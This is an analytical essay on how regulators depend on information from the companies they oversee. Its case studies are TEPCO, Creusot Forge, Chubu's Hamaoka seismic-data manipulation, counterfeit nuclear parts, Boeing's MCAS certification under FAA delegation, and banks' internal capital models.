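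Defenders of the method generally don't claim that the total is exact. George Apostolakis, a nuclear engineer who later served as an NRC commissioner, argued in *How Useful Is Quantitative Risk Assessment?* (2004) that the results should inform a decision together with other evidence and never be its only basis. Defenders also point out that the first large assessment, which the NRC published in 1975, suggested that small breaks in the cooling system contributed more to the risk than the large ones that had dominated the hearings. In the Three Mile Island accident four years later, coolant escaped through a stuck valve, much as it would through a small break. Plants also have enough minor failures to supply data on pumps, valves and generators, and records of near-accidents give a partial check on the modeled accident sequences.

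This defence is good when the method is used to compare weaknesses within a plant, since many of the doubtful assumptions affect both sides of the comparison. It is weaker when a regulator needs the absolute figure, for instance to decide that a severe accident is too unlikely to plan for, or that a plant with a suspected defect may keep running.

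## When companies withhold or falsify information

Mitsubishi's engineers seem to have believed their figures for San Onofre, but according to the NRC's inspector general, Maine Yankee's engineers did not disclose that a computer code was faulty, though they knew it was. In theory, a company gains little by withholding evidence, because a regulator that knows the company has it can assume it is unfavorable.

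### Why silence should reveal bad news

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom made this argument separately in 1981. Suppose that four companies each make an emergency pump and have tested it. The pumps deserve grades of 4 (the best), 3, 2 and 1. The regulator knows that every company has a test result, but not which company has which grade. The better it believes a pump to be, the more leniently it treats the maker. A company can disclose or withhold its result, but cannot fake one.

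If all four companies withhold their test results, the regulator can only assume the average grade, 2.5, for every pump. The makers of the grade 4 and grade 3 pumps gain by disclosing their results, so they do. The regulator then knows that the two silent companies' pumps are grades 2 and 1, and assumes 1.5 for both. The maker of the grade 2 pump then gains by disclosing too. Three companies have now disclosed without a law requiring it, and the regulator can infer that the fourth company's pump is grade 1.

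The argument assumes that the regulator can verify what companies disclose. If the maker of the grade 1 pump can forge a grade 4 result, the regulator learns nothing from a good test report.

It also assumes that the regulator knows the information exists. Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, showed in 1985 what can happen when that assumption fails. If the example includes four more companies, again with one pump of each grade, that have never tested their pumps, the regulator cannot tell a company that has no result from one that is hiding a bad result. Once the companies with the two best tested pumps disclose their results, six silent companies remain. Their grades add up to 13 (10 for the four untested pumps and 3 for the other two), an average of about 2.2. The companies that tested their pumps and found grades 1 and 2 now do better by saying nothing.

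The regulator must also be willing to act on a suspicion, which is harder for it than for a customer, who can pay less when a seller withholds information. A regulator that distrusts a reactor's owner needs legal grounds to stop a working reactor, and may face opposition from a ministry that wants the electricity.

### TEPCO's inspection records and its tsunami estimate

Japan's government announced in August 2002 that Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the country's largest utility, appeared to have falsified inspection and repair records at its three nuclear plants since the 1980s. Many of the 29 suspected cases it listed concerned cracks in the core shroud, a steel cylinder around the fuel that guides the cooling water. It emerged later that year that staff had also pumped air into a containment vessel during an official leak test, which hid how fast the vessel was losing pressure.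 Brookings' *Preventing Nuclear Meltdown*, an op-ed written soon after the Fukushima accident, reports that five top TEPCO executives resigned over the affair and that by 2007 seven of Japan's 12 utilities had admitted falsifying safety records.

Kei Sugaoka, who had inspected the Fukushima reactors for General Electric, blew the whistle on TEPCO by writing to the Japanese authorities in 2000. He later said that TEPCO had asked his team to cut footage of cracks from an inspection video. The authorities took two years to make the matter public, and in the meantime they gave TEPCO his name.

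The assumption that a regulator can verify what it receives failed for these records. A core shroud sits under water inside a radioactive vessel, and only the company and its contractors had looked at it. The regulator could have demanded to see the original video, but it had no particular reason to distrust the edited one.

TEPCO's tsunami estimate is a different kind of case because the company delayed reporting it rather than forging anything. In 2008 its engineers used a government assessment of where large earthquakes might occur off the Pacific coast to calculate that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The plant's design allowed for 5.7 metres, and the ground around the four oldest reactors was 10 metres above the sea. Managers did not consider the assumed earthquake well established and asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study it. TEPCO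 first gave the figure to the regulator, then called the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, on 7 March 2011. The tsunami that flooded the plant four days later reached about 15 metres.

The regulator did not know that this calculation existed, so it could not infer anything from TEPCO's silence. It still had reasons to ask. The government's earthquake assessment had been public since 2002, and TEPCO had told the regulator in 2009 that a repeat of a great ninth-century earthquake could bring a tsunami of about 8 metres, enough to flood the plant's seawater pumps. But according to Brookings, the regulator largely left operators to assess such risks, and it published voluntary guidelines when it could have made binding rules.

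The parliamentary commission on the accident attributed part of this passivity to the regulator's lack of expertise. It concluded in 2012 that the regulator knew less about nuclear technology than the utilities did, and that the utilities had used this advantage to delay or weaken new rules. In its view, the regulator and the utilities had in effect switched roles. On this account, the information asymmetry helped cause the regulator's capture, because officials who cannot judge a company's answers get used to accepting them.

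It is much less certain that earlier disclosure would have prevented the accident. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the government was not liable to residents. It reasoned that the actual earthquake and tsunami were much larger than the estimate had assumed, so a sea wall designed from that estimate would probably not have kept the water out. One judge dissented, arguing that the authorities could also have required watertight buildings. The dissent seems stronger on the engineering, since sealing electrical equipment rooms would have helped against waves of many sizes and from many directions.

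### The files at Creusot Forge

Creusot Forge, in Burgundy, makes very large steel parts for reactors. For every part, it keeps a manufacturing file that records the steel's composition, heat treatment and strength test results. Customers and regulators rely on this file because they can't cut samples out of a finished reactor vessel to test the steel.

A 2005 French order required makers of nuclear pressure equipment to show that their steel had the right properties throughout a forging. When Areva, the forge's owner, tested a part similar to the vessel head of the new Flamanville reactor, it found zones with too much carbon, which makes steel less tough. The French regulator, the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN), announced the problem in April 2015 and asked Areva to review the forge's past work. In spring 2016, Areva reported irregularities in about 400 files, some from the 1960s. About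 50 of them concerned parts in French reactors then in operation. The irregularities included inconsistent, altered or missing data on how the forge had made the parts and on test results.

ASN therefore deserves some of the credit for the discovery, although the company's own staff found the files. Customers' inspectors had visited the forge for decades without noticing the alterations. An altered file contains a complete and plausible set of numbers, so inspectors can detect the change only by comparing the file with the workshop's original notes or testing the steel.

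Électricité de France, which owned the reactors, was able to argue that the steel in most of the parts was still strong enough. The most serious case was a steam generator at Fessenheim 2, for which the forge had made one large component differently from how it had described to the regulator. ASN suspended the generator's certificate in July 2016, and the reactor did not run again until 2018. Although the generator was eventually approved, the forge was still at fault, because its staff had decided for themselves which departures from the specification mattered, and the engineers who were supposed to decide never saw the evidence.

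### Hamaoka: choosing the average in advance

The Hamaoka nuclear plant is on the coast about 200 kilometres west of Tokyo, in a region where seismologists expect a very large earthquake along the Nankai Trough. Its owner, Chubu Electric Power, shut it down at the government's request in 2011. The company applied to restart Unit 4 in February 2014 and Unit 3 in June 2015, according to The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026). It applied to the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), which Japan created after the Fukushima accident to replace its previous nuclear regulator.

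An applicant has to propose a "design basis ground motion", the strongest shaking the plant should be able to withstand. To obtain it, Chubu simulated earthquakes on nearby faults. Each simulation contains random elements, so repeated runs give different seismic waves. Chubu told the NRA that it made 20 sets of waves, averaged them and used the one closest to the average as representative.

Chubu's staff actually used two other methods, as Kamisawa (2026) explains in *Origin and Motivation of Data Fabrication of Design Basis Seismic Ground Motion*, an article for the Citizens' Nuclear Information Center (CNIC), a Japanese group critical of nuclear power. From about 2012 they produced batches of 20 waves until one batch gave a representative wave they liked. Later they also chose the wave first and then assembled 19 others around it so that it would be closest to the average. Chubu linked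 this second method to the NRA's request in May 2018 to assume that a fault beside the plant could rupture closer to the surface, which makes the shaking stronger. Nuclear Engineering International reported that a contractor made the selections from more than 1,000 data points, and in some cases from nearly 30,000.

An invented example shows how far a company can lower an average by choosing its sample. Suppose 1,000 simulated waves have peak accelerations spread evenly between 600 and 1,400 gal (gravity is 981 gal), so the true average is 1,000. An honest random sample of 20 waves will average within about 100 gal of that 95% of the time. A company that draws 50 such samples and keeps the lowest will typically get about 880. If it instead starts with a wave of 700 gal and picks the other 19 from the roughly 250 waves between 600 and 800, it can easily present a set that averages 700. The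 real comparison uses the whole pattern of shaking at different frequencies, but the selection works the same way.

Every wave in such a set is a correct simulation, so a reviewer who reran the chosen one would get the same answer as Chubu. To detect the selection, the reviewer would have to draw 20 new waves at random, and their average would be very unlikely to be near 700. The Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA) evidently did not do this before it broadly approved the ground motion in September 2023. In a notice that April, *Cases in which errors were found in materials related to natural disasters* (2023), the NRA had said that its reviews assume applicants supply accurate and timely information.

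According to The Japan News' *Japan's Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (2026), an informant told the NRA about the manipulation through its whistleblower channel in February 2025, and NRA officials interviewed the informant and questioned Chubu. Press reports describe the informant as external, while CNIC refers to an internal whistleblower. Chubu admitted the misconduct to the NRA in December 2025 and announced it on 5 January 2026.

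People inside Chubu Electric first complained in 2018, according to Japan Today's *Chubu Electric admits rigging quake-resistance data at nuclear plant*. Outside lawyers who later investigated for the company found that senior management had dismissed warnings from 2019 and 2021, according to World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026). ABC News' *Japanese utility execs resign over falsified quake safety data for 2 nuclear reactors* (2026), an Associated Press story, reports that top managers had made an early restart a key business target and had harshly reprimanded the team responsible for the application over the slow review. The lawyers did not link the president or the chairman directly to the manipulation.

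CNIC had questioned the committee's neutrality because one member had formerly worked for the NRA and represented TEPCO. The committee still found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). Arguably worse, the NRA's own inspection found that the misconduct continued after officials began their questioning in May 2025, affecting 69 of the 225 data sets, according to Jiji Press' *Chubu Electric Continued N-Plant Data Fraud during Probe* (2026). The inspectors also found that Chubu had kept almost no records of how it arrived at the ground motion.

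The company had an obvious motive, since a lower figure means cheaper strengthening work and a faster restart. Kamisawa's more specific guess, which nobody has confirmed, is that staff wanted to avoid exceeding by much the 1,200 gal benchmark Chubu was already using for the older units. Chubu's estimate for the nearby fault peaked at 1,115 gal in one direction, not far below that benchmark.

Chubu withdrew both applications in September 2026, and its president and chairman resigned. On 6 November, the industry ministry ordered the company to improve its operations. According to *Chubu Electric Submits Improvement Plan over Hamaoka Scandal* (2026), the company delivered its plan on 26 November and announced action against seven former executives. The reactors never ran under the manipulated figures, so the figures did not expose the public to the risk of an earthquake at a plant built too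 weakly. But the NRA had already accepted them, and none of the remaining steps in its review was designed to detect the manipulation.

There is disagreement over whether the NRA should now add such a step. CNIC wants applicants to hand over primary data and a traceable record of each calculation. On 24 November a Communist member of parliament asked the NRA to run its own cross-check analyses, and it declined, according to *規制委が独自解析を* (2026) in his party's newspaper, Shimbun Akahata. The NRA is reasonably worried about doing the operators' work for them, but drawing fresh samples for a few of the most important faults would be little work compared with a review that lasted more than ten years.

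### Counterfeit parts in American plants

Licensees can also be deceived. A counterfeit valve or circuit breaker comes with a false label and often false certificates, and the plant's buyers may know no more about it than the regulator does. In two 2022 reports, the NRC's inspector general concluded that most, if not all, US plants contain counterfeit, fraudulent or suspect parts, according to ENR's *More 'Fraudulent' Parts in US Nuclear Plants Than Known, IG Reports Claim*.

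Nobody knew how many cases there were. Industry groups had listed fewer than ten possible cases since 2016, while the Department of Energy had identified more than 100 in a single year, E&E News reported. The department's count comes from its own sites, which are very different from commercial reactors, so it cannot be used to measure the number of cases there. It does suggest that an organisation that collects such reports will find many more cases than one that does not. The inspector general found that the NRC had no process for collecting and assessing these reports, and that its offices labelled and handled the same kind of information differently.

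Part of the gap comes from the reporting rule, which covers only defects that could substantially affect safety. In one case a pump shaft snapped after a short time in use, and the plant found that it was counterfeit. The compliance manager did not report it, on the grounds that the rule covers only parts in service, which presumably excluded a shaft that had already broken. At another plant, instruments for detecting broken steam lines were failing unusually often. The investigators suspected fraudulent components but could not confirm this because the plant had not been required to report the repairs.

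A reporting threshold of this kind is defensible for a single plant, since the NRC does not need a report on every faulty bearing. But counterfeiters usually sell to many customers, and a shaft that poses no danger at one plant may be identical to one in an emergency pump at another. Plants warn each other through industry bodies, which leaves the NRC dependent on the industry to learn how widespread a problem is.

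NRC managers said they generally agreed with the findings and offered no formal comments. A spokesperson added, correctly, that nothing in the inquiry suggested an immediate safety concern, but the inspector general had been unable to identify specific hazards because plants and the agency had collected so little information. The Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the operators, pointed to the industry's checks on suppliers. The NRC had started work on a rule about counterfeits but stopped in 2016, a decision Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists attributed to a wish to reduce the industry's costs. The inspector general did not substantiate a claim that the NRC had lowered its standards, though it found several examples that appeared to support the claim.

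### Who finds out

Whistleblowers exposed TEPCO's records and Chubu's seismic data. At Creusot, a test required by regulation led to the discovery. The counterfeit shaft was discovered because it broke. TEPCO disclosed the 2008 estimate itself, but too late. No competitor made any of these discoveries, although economists have long hoped that rivals would. Milgrom and John Roberts argued in 1986 that a poorly informed decision-maker can still reach the right answer if parties with opposed interests all have the facts, since somebody will always gain by revealing them. Japanese utilities rarely compete over reactor safety, and outsiders have no access to their files. Cars are easier to buy and test, so independent researchers were able to uncover Volkswagen's emissions cheating.

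Regulators sometimes catch alterations in company documents. In 2020, NRA officials noticed that the Japan Atomic Power Company had changed its descriptions of rock samples from beneath the Tsuruga plant between submissions. The company denied any intention to deceive. The officials could see the change because they had an earlier version to compare, whereas for Hamaoka they had received only the final selection.

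An informant can reveal that work was not done as described, which no finished document would show. But this information tends to arrive late. Chubu's manipulation had gone on for some 13 years when the NRA received its tip. The information's value also depends on what the recipient does with it. Chubu ignored its own staff, and Japan's authorities revealed Sugaoka's identity to the company he had accused. The NRC dealt for ten years with an informant who made repeated claims about counterfeit parts. It asked for specific details, which the person apparently never gave, and decided that the information did not meet its criteria for an allegation. In 2014 it reassured the informant that one plant had a system for handling defective equipment, but the inspector general later found that the plant had no such system.

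An agency cannot investigate every vague complaint, but the people best placed to notice counterfeit parts may be mechanics or buyers who see a pattern but cannot prove it. The NRA's channel at least promises to protect an informant's identity. That matters because in a specialised team of perhaps a dozen people, a manager can often guess who talked. Hiroshi Yamagata, a safety engineer at Nagaoka University of Technology, told The Japan News that seismic data requires such specialised expertise that a lack of oversight within the company may have allowed misconduct to grow.

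### What legal penalties can reach

Lying, withholding and not looking all leave a regulator uninformed, but a prosecutor has to prove different things about each.

A lie can be punished only if the law forbids it and someone can prove that the speaker knew the truth. Japan's reactor law had no penalty for false statements in an application, according to The Straits Times' *Japan nuclear regulator eyes penalties for false reactor restart filings*. Jiji Press' *虚偽申請に刑事罰検討* (2026) reports that the NRA decided in May 2026 to seek criminal penalties and aims to put a bill before parliament in 2027 that would probably cover companies as well as individuals. In the United States, a knowing and material lie to a federal agency is already a crime that can bring up to five years in prison.

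How well a penalty deters depends on the chance of being caught. If falsifying an analysis saves a company 10 billion yen and the company expects to be caught one time in ten, the fine must exceed 100 billion yen to make honesty cheaper. The NRA says that manipulation like Chubu's is technically difficult to detect during a review. Its proposal to make companies create and keep records of how they prepared their documents may therefore do more good than the criminal penalties, because such records make discovery more likely and give prosecutors evidence of what people knew. So far, Chubu has asked the former president who was in office during the misconduct to voluntarily return half of six months' pay.

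Withholding information is harder to punish than falsifying it, because someone must first define what a company has to disclose. A narrow duty would miss the counterfeit shaft, while a very broad one would cover every preliminary calculation and overwhelm reviewers with material that the engineers themselves did not believe. TEPCO's managers could say, with some justification, that the 15.7-metre figure assumed an earthquake nobody had shown to be possible there. A sensible rule would probably require companies to report any estimate far above the design limit, along with their doubts about it, and let the regulator decide how seriously to take those doubts. Even then, enforcement may be lax. The Brookings op-ed cites 24 cases in which US plants had failed to report equipment defects to the NRC, and notes that the agency had imposed no penalties for such failures in eight years.

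Rules against withholding or falsifying information largely don't cover a company's failure to look for it. A company that never tests a part, or never looks closely at a reactor's lid, has no findings to falsify or withhold. American criminal courts can treat a person who deliberately avoids learning a fact as if he knew it, but the prosecutor must show that he believed it was probably true and took steps to avoid confirming it, so ordinary neglect doesn't qualify. Heavy penalties for withholding can make the problem worse, because they give a cautious manager a reason not to commission a study that might produce a reportable result.

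The law can prevent this by requiring the test itself, as the French order on steel did. In the example with eight pump makers, the two with bad results could hide only because four others had never tested. If all eight must test, and the regulator can check the results, it can again infer that a maker that stays silent has bad results.

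## When the company makes the assessment: aircraft and banks

At Hamaoka, Chubu supplied a misleading analysis, but government officials still had to read and accept it. In some industries, the company's own staff also review and accept the analysis. American aircraft certification depends heavily on delegation, under which a company engineer decides on the government's behalf whether a system meets the rules. Officials may see little more than the conclusion. Large banks similarly use their own models to calculate how much capital the law requires them to hold. Loans default often enough for economists to measure how far these self-assessments favour the bank, but nobody can make the same measurement for aircraft.

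### How the FAA delegates its work

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve a new aircraft design before airlines can fly it. The manufacturer has to show that the design complies with the rules, and someone then has to decide whether the evidence is sufficient. US law lets the FAA delegate that decision to qualified private individuals, and the agency has done so for more than 50 years.

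The present scheme, Organization Designation Authorization, dates from 2005. The FAA authorises a company to set up a unit of its own employees to act for the agency. During the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX, these employees were called authorized representatives. A representative might read a safety analysis that a colleague had written and sign a form stating that the analysis satisfies a particular regulation. The FAA is supposed to delegate well-understood or low-risk items, keep new and safety-critical ones, and review the representatives' work according to risk.

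After two MAX aircraft crashed, the FAA asked 28 specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine how it had certified the flight controls. According to their report, the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), Boeing's delegation unit had about 1,500 people and the FAA office that oversaw it had 45. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and they covered five Boeing aircraft programmes.

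The FAA also delegated more of the MAX's certification to Boeing as the work went on. In 2013 it gave Boeing 28 of 87 tasks, and by November 2016, four months before approval, Boeing had 79 of 91. These figures come from a timeline by the Transportation Department's internal watchdog, the DOT Office of Inspector General (2020), and *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, 2020) repeats them.

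A representative acts for the FAA but depends on the company for salary and promotion. In a 2016 Boeing survey of its representatives, 39 percent of respondents said they had perceived "undue pressure", and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. Under Boeing's procedures, representatives with a difficult question were also supposed to try to settle it inside the unit before going to the FAA's engineers.

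### How MCAS became more powerful

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and they sit in a different position under the wing. This made the nose tend to rise in some steep manoeuvres. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS acted when a sensor showed a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

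Engineers certify such a system through a hazard assessment. They classify each possible failure by its effects and show that it is rare enough for its class. A "major" failure may happen about once in 100,000 flight hours, and a "hazardous" one about once in 10 million. The limit for a "catastrophic" failure is one in a billion, and FAA guidance adds that no single fault may cause it. A catastrophic rating for MCAS would therefore have ruled out a design that depended on one sensor.

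Boeing rated a false activation as major in normal flight and as hazardous only near the edge of the aircraft's operating range. For the hazardous case, it multiplied the chance of a fault by 1/1,000, the assumed chance of flying in that part of the range. The fault could therefore occur once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit of one in 10 million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review noted that this use of the factor was not standard industry practice.

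The ratings also depended on Boeing's assumption that a pilot would respond in four seconds, one to notice the problem and three to react. MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, or 1.08 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome easily. The four-second figure came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know which fault is coming. The international team found no study that supported it, and in a NASA experiment working airline pilots had responded much more slowly, even to events they were expecting.

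In the original design this assumption mattered little. MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, a limit it would reach in about two seconds whatever the pilot did. Then flight tests showed that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at low speed, where the stabiliser has to move further to have the same effect. In March 2016 Boeing's programme managers approved a stronger version with a limit of 2.5 degrees, which took about nine seconds to reach. A pilot who reacted in four seconds would stop the movement less than halfway, but one who took ten would react only after it had finished. The software could also reset and activate again after the pilot had corrected it.

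Boeing did not consistently update its safety assessments for the stronger version of MCAS. According to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, Boeing's simulator tests also left out the false sensor reading, which sets off several other alarms at once. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor caused MCAS to push the nose of a Lion Air MAX down more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed off Indonesia. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after a similar failure on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people on board. The first safety issues listed in the FAA's (2022) summary of its review of the aircraft were MCAS's reliance on a single sensor, its repeated commands and the extent of its authority.

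### What the FAA was not told

The congressional investigators collected about 600,000 pages of records, many of them internal Boeing documents. The table lists what people at Boeing had known, according to the investigation.

| Date | At Boeing | At the FAA |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | A test pilot in a simulator took more than 10 seconds to respond to a false activation and judged the result "catastrophic" | Four representatives knew of the test, but investigators found no evidence that any of them told the agency |
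| June 2013 | Staff agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system, because calling it new might bring more certification work and pilot training | A representative approved the plan, apparently without telling the agency |
| 2015–16 | A representative asked about failure of a single sensor, and one later raised repeated activation | The representative did not pass on the 2016 concerns |
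| March 2016 | Managers approved the stronger MCAS | Hours later, officials who did not know of the change let Boeing remove MCAS from the pilots' manual |
| 2017–18 | Boeing delivered aircraft knowing that a warning of disagreement between the sensors did not work on most of them | A representative knew and did not report it |

Democratic staff wrote the committee's report, and its language is harsh, but the documents support the main sequence of events. The investigators acknowledged that not all of this broke FAA rules. For example, Boeing had no duty to hand over the simulator result. But in a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decides how much training pilots need. A jury acquitted one of the two in 2022.

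As at San Onofre, people inside the company had noticed the weak point years before it caused harm. At Boeing, however, some of them were acting for the FAA at the time. The FAA in effect had its own reviewers close to the problem, but what they learned did not reach the agency.

### What the FAA did not connect

The DOT Office of Inspector General found that FAA flight-test staff knew of the stronger version of MCAS, while key certification engineers and the officials responsible for pilot training said they did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review reached a similar conclusion. Boeing had spread the description of MCAS over several documents, many of them revisions of papers for the previous 737, and had delivered them to separate FAA groups.

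The agency also received only a summary of the hazard assessment. Boeing kept the underlying analysis, including important assumptions about pilots, in internal papers. The summary arrived too late for the FAA to influence the design. The agency had at first kept the safety documents on MCAS for its own engineers, but it later delegated those too. A 2021 audit by the inspector general concluded that weaknesses in the FAA's guidance and processes had led to a "significant misunderstanding" of the software, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021).

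The international team believed that FAA involvement in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. That seems right, because the single sensor would have been an obvious thing to question for anyone with one complete, current description of the system. However, the team was judging in hindsight, and direct review has also failed. In 2013 a battery caught fire on a parked Boeing 787, and the NTSB found that Boeing's safety assessment had not considered the worst effects of such a fire. FAA staff had reviewed that assessment without noticing the omission.

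Regulators did not always act on better information either. After the Lion Air crash, FAA analysts estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency reminded pilots of the procedure for a runaway stabiliser and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash came about three months after the estimate.

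### The case for delegation

Most aviation authorities delegate, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review did not recommend that the FAA stop. It concluded that extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the authority stays involved and keeps enough experienced staff. The manufacturer's engineers know the product far better than any official could. Boeing's representatives asked the right questions about MCAS, and it isn't clear that an FAA engineer responsible for several systems would have thought of them as early.

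Scale is the other practical argument. To replace Boeing's unit, the FAA would need about 1,500 more specialists for one company, and it would have to recruit many of them from Boeing and its suppliers. Once they moved, they would start to lose touch with current design work.

Defenders can also point to aviation's safety record. When the international team reported in 2019, US airlines had lost one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. Worldwide, there had been about one fatal airliner crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over the previous five years. The industry achieved this record while manufacturers did most of the certification work. According to the inspector general, four US manufacturers approved about 94 percent of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018.

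Flying has been very safe even with extensive delegation, but the safety record doesn't establish that delegation made it so, because pilot training, air traffic control, maintenance and accident investigation all improved over the same decades. Much of the record also comes from older designs whose faults had already been found in service.

### Judging the engineers instead of the aircraft

The sociologist John Downer, who with Ramana criticised reactor accident estimates, argued in 2010 that aviation regulators delegate because they cannot really judge a modern aircraft for themselves. Tests and calculations always involve judgments, such as whether a simulator is realistic enough or which failures are worth considering, and only people close to the design can make these well. The regulator therefore assesses the people as a proxy for the aircraft, asking whether the engineers are competent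 and honest and whether the company has earned trust.

This fits much of what the FAA did. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing spent part of its time auditing the delegation unit and interviewing representatives, and its engineers often lacked the experience to challenge technical claims.

Downer's account implies that the FAA should at least have judged Boeing's people well, but the evidence suggests it did not. By 2015 the FAA had 13 enforcement investigations open against Boeing, most of them about failures to correct known problems or report them promptly. It settled them that December for $12 million, with further penalties if Boeing failed to improve. The settlement also barred the two most senior people in Boeing's delegation unit from advocating for the company. Over the following year, the FAA delegated more of the work on the MAX to Boeing. It already had reason to doubt Boeing's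 people, even without the company's survey on undue pressure, which reached Congress through a whistleblower.

The MAX also counts against the stronger part of Downer's claim. Someone without years of work on flight controls could have asked what would happen if the one sensor failed, or whether an airline pilot would react in four seconds. Outsiders can judge some parts of a complex machine if they have a full description of it. Downer's argument is more persuasive about the earlier step of recognizing, among thousands of pages, that a modest change to an existing system deserves a day of a scarce engineer's time. The FAA relied on Boeing's people to point out the change, and some of them had decided to play it down.

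### The door plug and the limits on Boeing

Congress kept delegation but tightened it in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that moves the flight controls without a pilot's command, and the agency approves individual representatives. That same month, staff of the Republican-controlled Senate Commerce Committee reported that Boeing had improperly influenced FAA simulator tests of pilots' reactions while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

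The next serious failure was in manufacturing. On 5 January 2024, a panel blew out of the side of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 that had taken off from Portland, Oregon, minutes earlier. All 177 people on board survived. The panel, called a door plug, fills an opening that some airlines use for an extra exit. The NTSB found that the four bolts meant to secure it were missing. Workers at Boeing's factory had opened the plug in September 2023 so that others could repair rivets, but nobody had created the record that Boeing's procedure required, so nothing prompted later inspectors to look for the bolts.

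In June 2025 the NTSB blamed the accident on Boeing's failure to train, guide and supervise its factory workers adequately, and named ineffective FAA oversight as a contributing factor. *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2024) had already called those processes "not effective".

Every new aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. The FAA took the job of issuing these for the MAX away from Boeing in 2019, and it issued the Alaska aircraft's certificate itself, so delegation alone is not to blame. A government inspector looking over a finished aircraft cannot see bolts behind a cabin wall, and depends on factory records much as a Boeing employee would.

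After the accident, the FAA grounded similar aircraft for inspection, put more inspectors in the factories and limited Boeing to making 38 MAX aircraft a month. It began to relax these controls in 2025. In May it renewed Boeing's delegation authority for three years. In September it let Boeing resume issuing airworthiness certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the FAA issuing them in alternate weeks. In October it raised the monthly limit to 42.

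The FAA argued that the change would free its inspectors to watch production, where they could see more than on a finished aircraft. The door plug case supports that argument. But earlier in September the agency had proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing, partly because an employee had allegedly pressed a representative to approve a 737 after the representative had judged it noncompliant. The 2016 survey had recorded the same kind of pressure.

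The alternating weeks could also provide evidence about bias. If Boeing's representatives record fewer faults per aircraft than FAA inspectors do in the same factory, they are probably more lenient.

### How far banks' own estimates lean

Economists have made similar comparisons for banks. A bank funds its loans mostly with borrowed money, including deposits, and partly with its owners' money, called capital, which absorbs losses first. Capital protects depositors and taxpayers, but owners usually prefer to supply less. The international Basel rules require a bank to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of its loans and other assets, weighted for risk.

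Under the standardised approach, the regulator sets the weights. For example, a loan to a company without a credit rating normally counts at 100 percent. Since 2007, European banks have been able to use their own models instead if a supervisor approves. The bank estimates the chance that a borrower will default within a year, and a formula in the rules turns this into a risk weight, with the aim of covering losses in all but the worst year in a thousand. The figures below are for a €10 million loan to a large company under the original formula, with standard assumptions about the loan's length and the loss if the company defaults.

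| Estimated chance of default | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 105.6% | €845,000 |
| 1.0% | 92.3% | €739,000 |
| 0.5% | 69.6% | €557,000 |

A bank that estimates a borrower's risk of default at 0.5 percent when it is really 1.5 percent has to hold about a third less capital. The supervisor approves the bank's model but cannot check every estimate. Even examiners who work full time inside large banks see only a sample. Some people now propose the same arrangement for AI companies.

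Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The limits of model-based regulation*, tested these estimates using loan-level data from Germany. German banks moved to the new approach one portfolio at a time, so a bank could have some loans under its own model and others still under the standard weights. The economists compared the two groups of loans, and also compared the banks' predictions with actual defaults. In an earlier version of the study, they estimated that the models underpredicted default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the models defaulted more often and lost more money than the others, yet carried lower risk weights.

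The banks also charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that their lending staff recognised risks missing from the official estimates. The underreporting was greater at banks that gained more from it. An honest error in the models would not obviously produce either pattern.

The 2008–09 recession began soon after the change, and a model built on calmer years would have underpredicted defaults even if the bank had not biased it. Comparing loans under both approaches in the same period removes much of this problem, but not all of it, because banks helped decide which portfolios moved first, and those may have differed in ways the data do not capture.

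Matthew Plosser and João Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, avoided this difficulty in a 2014 study of syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Each bank reports its own estimate of the loan's risk, so differences in the loans cannot explain differences in the estimates. Banks with less capital gave lower estimates, and their bias was greatest for large, risky and opaque loans. Across a portfolio, the gap in the estimated chance of default could reach one percentage point.

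The study compares banks' estimates with each other rather than with later defaults, so it shows that banks disagree but not which of them is right. Banks short of capital might also have worse models. However, the link remained when the study compared each bank with itself at different times, so fixed differences in model quality are a less likely explanation. The estimates date from a trial period, before they determined how much capital US banks had to hold, and the bias might have been larger once they did.

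Neither study gives a number that applies to aircraft. An optimistic default estimate saves a bank money immediately, while the cost may appear years later or fall on somebody else. The MAX accidents cost Boeing more than $20 billion, and a manufacturer that foresaw such losses would have a strong reason to be careful. But the studies show that approved experts working under detailed rules can produce estimates that favour their employer, and that this bias is larger when the employer has more to gain and the estimates are harder to check. Boeing had much to gain from presenting MCAS as a minor addition, and the FAA had little chance of checking.

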